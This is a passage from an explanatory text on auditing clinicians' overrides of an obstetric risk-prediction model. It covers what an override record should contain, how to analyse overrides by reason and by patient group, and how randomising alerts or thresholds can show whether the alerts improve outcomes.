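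Rare outcomes are an even bigger obstacle. In the INFANT trial, 0.7% of babies had a poor outcome, so a group of 1,000 similar women would have about seven such babies. If the model identified five of the seven and midwives identified four, the model's apparent advantage would rest on one baby. Past treatment distorts the comparison further, as it may have done for the midwives' referrals in Chile.

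Under the oversight rules described in the previous section, someone would also need to be able to reverse the decisions left to the model. It might be more realistic to use the model to choose who reviews each case first. For example, the software could send women with incomplete records straight to a consultant and the others to a midwife, who could still disagree with the score.

### What an override record should contain

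If a log contains only "alert dismissed", a reviewer cannot tell whether the dismissal was sensible. A useful record has six parts, shown here for a fictional woman.

| Field | Example entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Prior judgement | "Routine care", entered at 10:04 | Shows whether the score changed the midwife's mind |
| Score | 8% within two weeks; threshold 5%; model version; blood pressure used | Lets an auditor reconstruct what she saw |
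| Action | Sent home, with a blood pressure check tomorrow | Separates a partial response from no response |
| Reason | Wrong cuff size; repeat reading 128/80 | Separates a new fact from a general impression |
| Time | Score shown at 10:05; decision at 10:21 | Reveals late alerts and instant dismissals |
| Outcome | No pre-eclampsia after two weeks | Allows the service to check the decision later |

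The service needs the same record when staff follow the advice. Without it, an auditor could find wrong overrides but would miss cases in which a midwife followed a bad score.

The software can fill in the score, the times and often the action. Staff should only have to enter their prior judgement and the reason, because they tend to neglect duplicate paperwork, as they did with the Tommy's tool.

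A short list of reasons for overriding the model, with space for a note, makes records easier to compare. The list might include a faulty or outdated input, a new finding, the woman's choice, a lack of beds, and the clinician's overall judgement. The last option is important because, without it, some staff who have no specific fact to name will pick whichever reason closes the window fastest.

The outcome is the hardest field to complete. A woman sent home may give birth at another hospital, and if nobody follows her up, the decision to override the model will look successful.

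### Auditing overrides by reason and patient group

Suppose a service reviews 400 women whom staff sent home although the model recommended admission at a 5% threshold.

| Reason | Women sent home | Became ill | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty or outdated input | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The woman's choice | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| No bed | 60 | 5 | 8.3% |
| Overall judgement | 160 | 16 | 10% |
| Total | 400 | 28 | 7% |

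The total event rate of 7% suggests that staff override the model too often, but a general instruction to follow it would be a mistake. Overrides based on faulty inputs are working well, though it would be better to fix the inputs. Overrides based on overall judgement need attention because their event rate is well above the threshold.

For women who chose to go home, the auditor should check whether the midwife told them about the risk, not what the event rate was. In the earlier example, a bed shortage raised the threshold to about 9.5%, so an event rate of 8.3% might be defensible for the midwife and still show that the hospital needs more beds.

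The auditor should then compare patient groups. Suppose that, among the 160 overrides based on overall judgement, ten of the 60 women who needed an interpreter became ill (17%), compared with six of the 100 who did not need one (6%). Staff may be missing symptoms that women in the first group cannot easily describe. But with only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the interpreter group runs from about 9% to 28%, so the auditor should read the notes before concluding that care was unequal.

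High override rates in one group can also mean that the model is wrong for that group, as some clinicians suspected of the old birth calculator. To tell the two explanations apart, the auditor needs the event rate among all flagged women in the group, including those whom staff admitted. Even that rate can understate the risk if admission prevented some of the illness.

Expert review can assess the quality of an alert's advice and of the clinician's response, which event rates don't measure. In the second Penda trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians had followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%.

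Agweyu and colleagues found far more unjustified responses than bad advice. However, the reviewing physicians were working from records and may not have known that a drug was out of stock or that a patient had refused a test. An obstetric audit could capture some of this information by asking clinicians for their reasons when they make the decision. It should also hide the outcome from reviewers at first, to avoid the hindsight that may have influenced INFANT's panels.

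### Randomising alerts and thresholds

An audit can find suspicious patterns, but it can't show whether the alerts improve outcomes. It can compare women whose scores staff followed with women whose scores they overrode, but, as described earlier, we can't observe what would have happened to each woman if staff had made the opposite choice.

Randomly hiding some alerts solves much of this problem. The software calculates a score for every woman but shows the alert for only half of them. At Penda, about 80% of visits ended without a red alert among clinicians who could see the alerts, which could be mistaken for 80% compliance. But the figure was about 60% among clinicians who could not see them, so showing the alerts accounted for roughly 20 percentage points of the 80%.

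A hospital can randomise the alert threshold to avoid hiding alerts for women whose risk is obviously high, which would be hard to defend. Suppose its obstetricians agree that women with a predicted risk below 3% should go home and women above 8% should be admitted, but disagree about those in between. The software could use a 3% threshold for a random half of the women and 8% for the rest. Only women between 3% and 8% would be treated differently, so comparing their outcomes would estimate the effect of alerting at that level of risk. The trial would need ethical approval and a plan for stopping early if one group did worse.

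As in INFANT, staff could carry lessons from one group to the other. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces this problem but requires more women.

Even a trial that randomised individual women would need about 350 in each group to detect a rise in admissions from 30% to 40%, and about 6,700 in each group to detect a fall in serious illness from 5% to 4%. If one woman in ten had a risk between the two thresholds, hospitals would have to screen about 135,000 women for the larger trial, which few could do alone.
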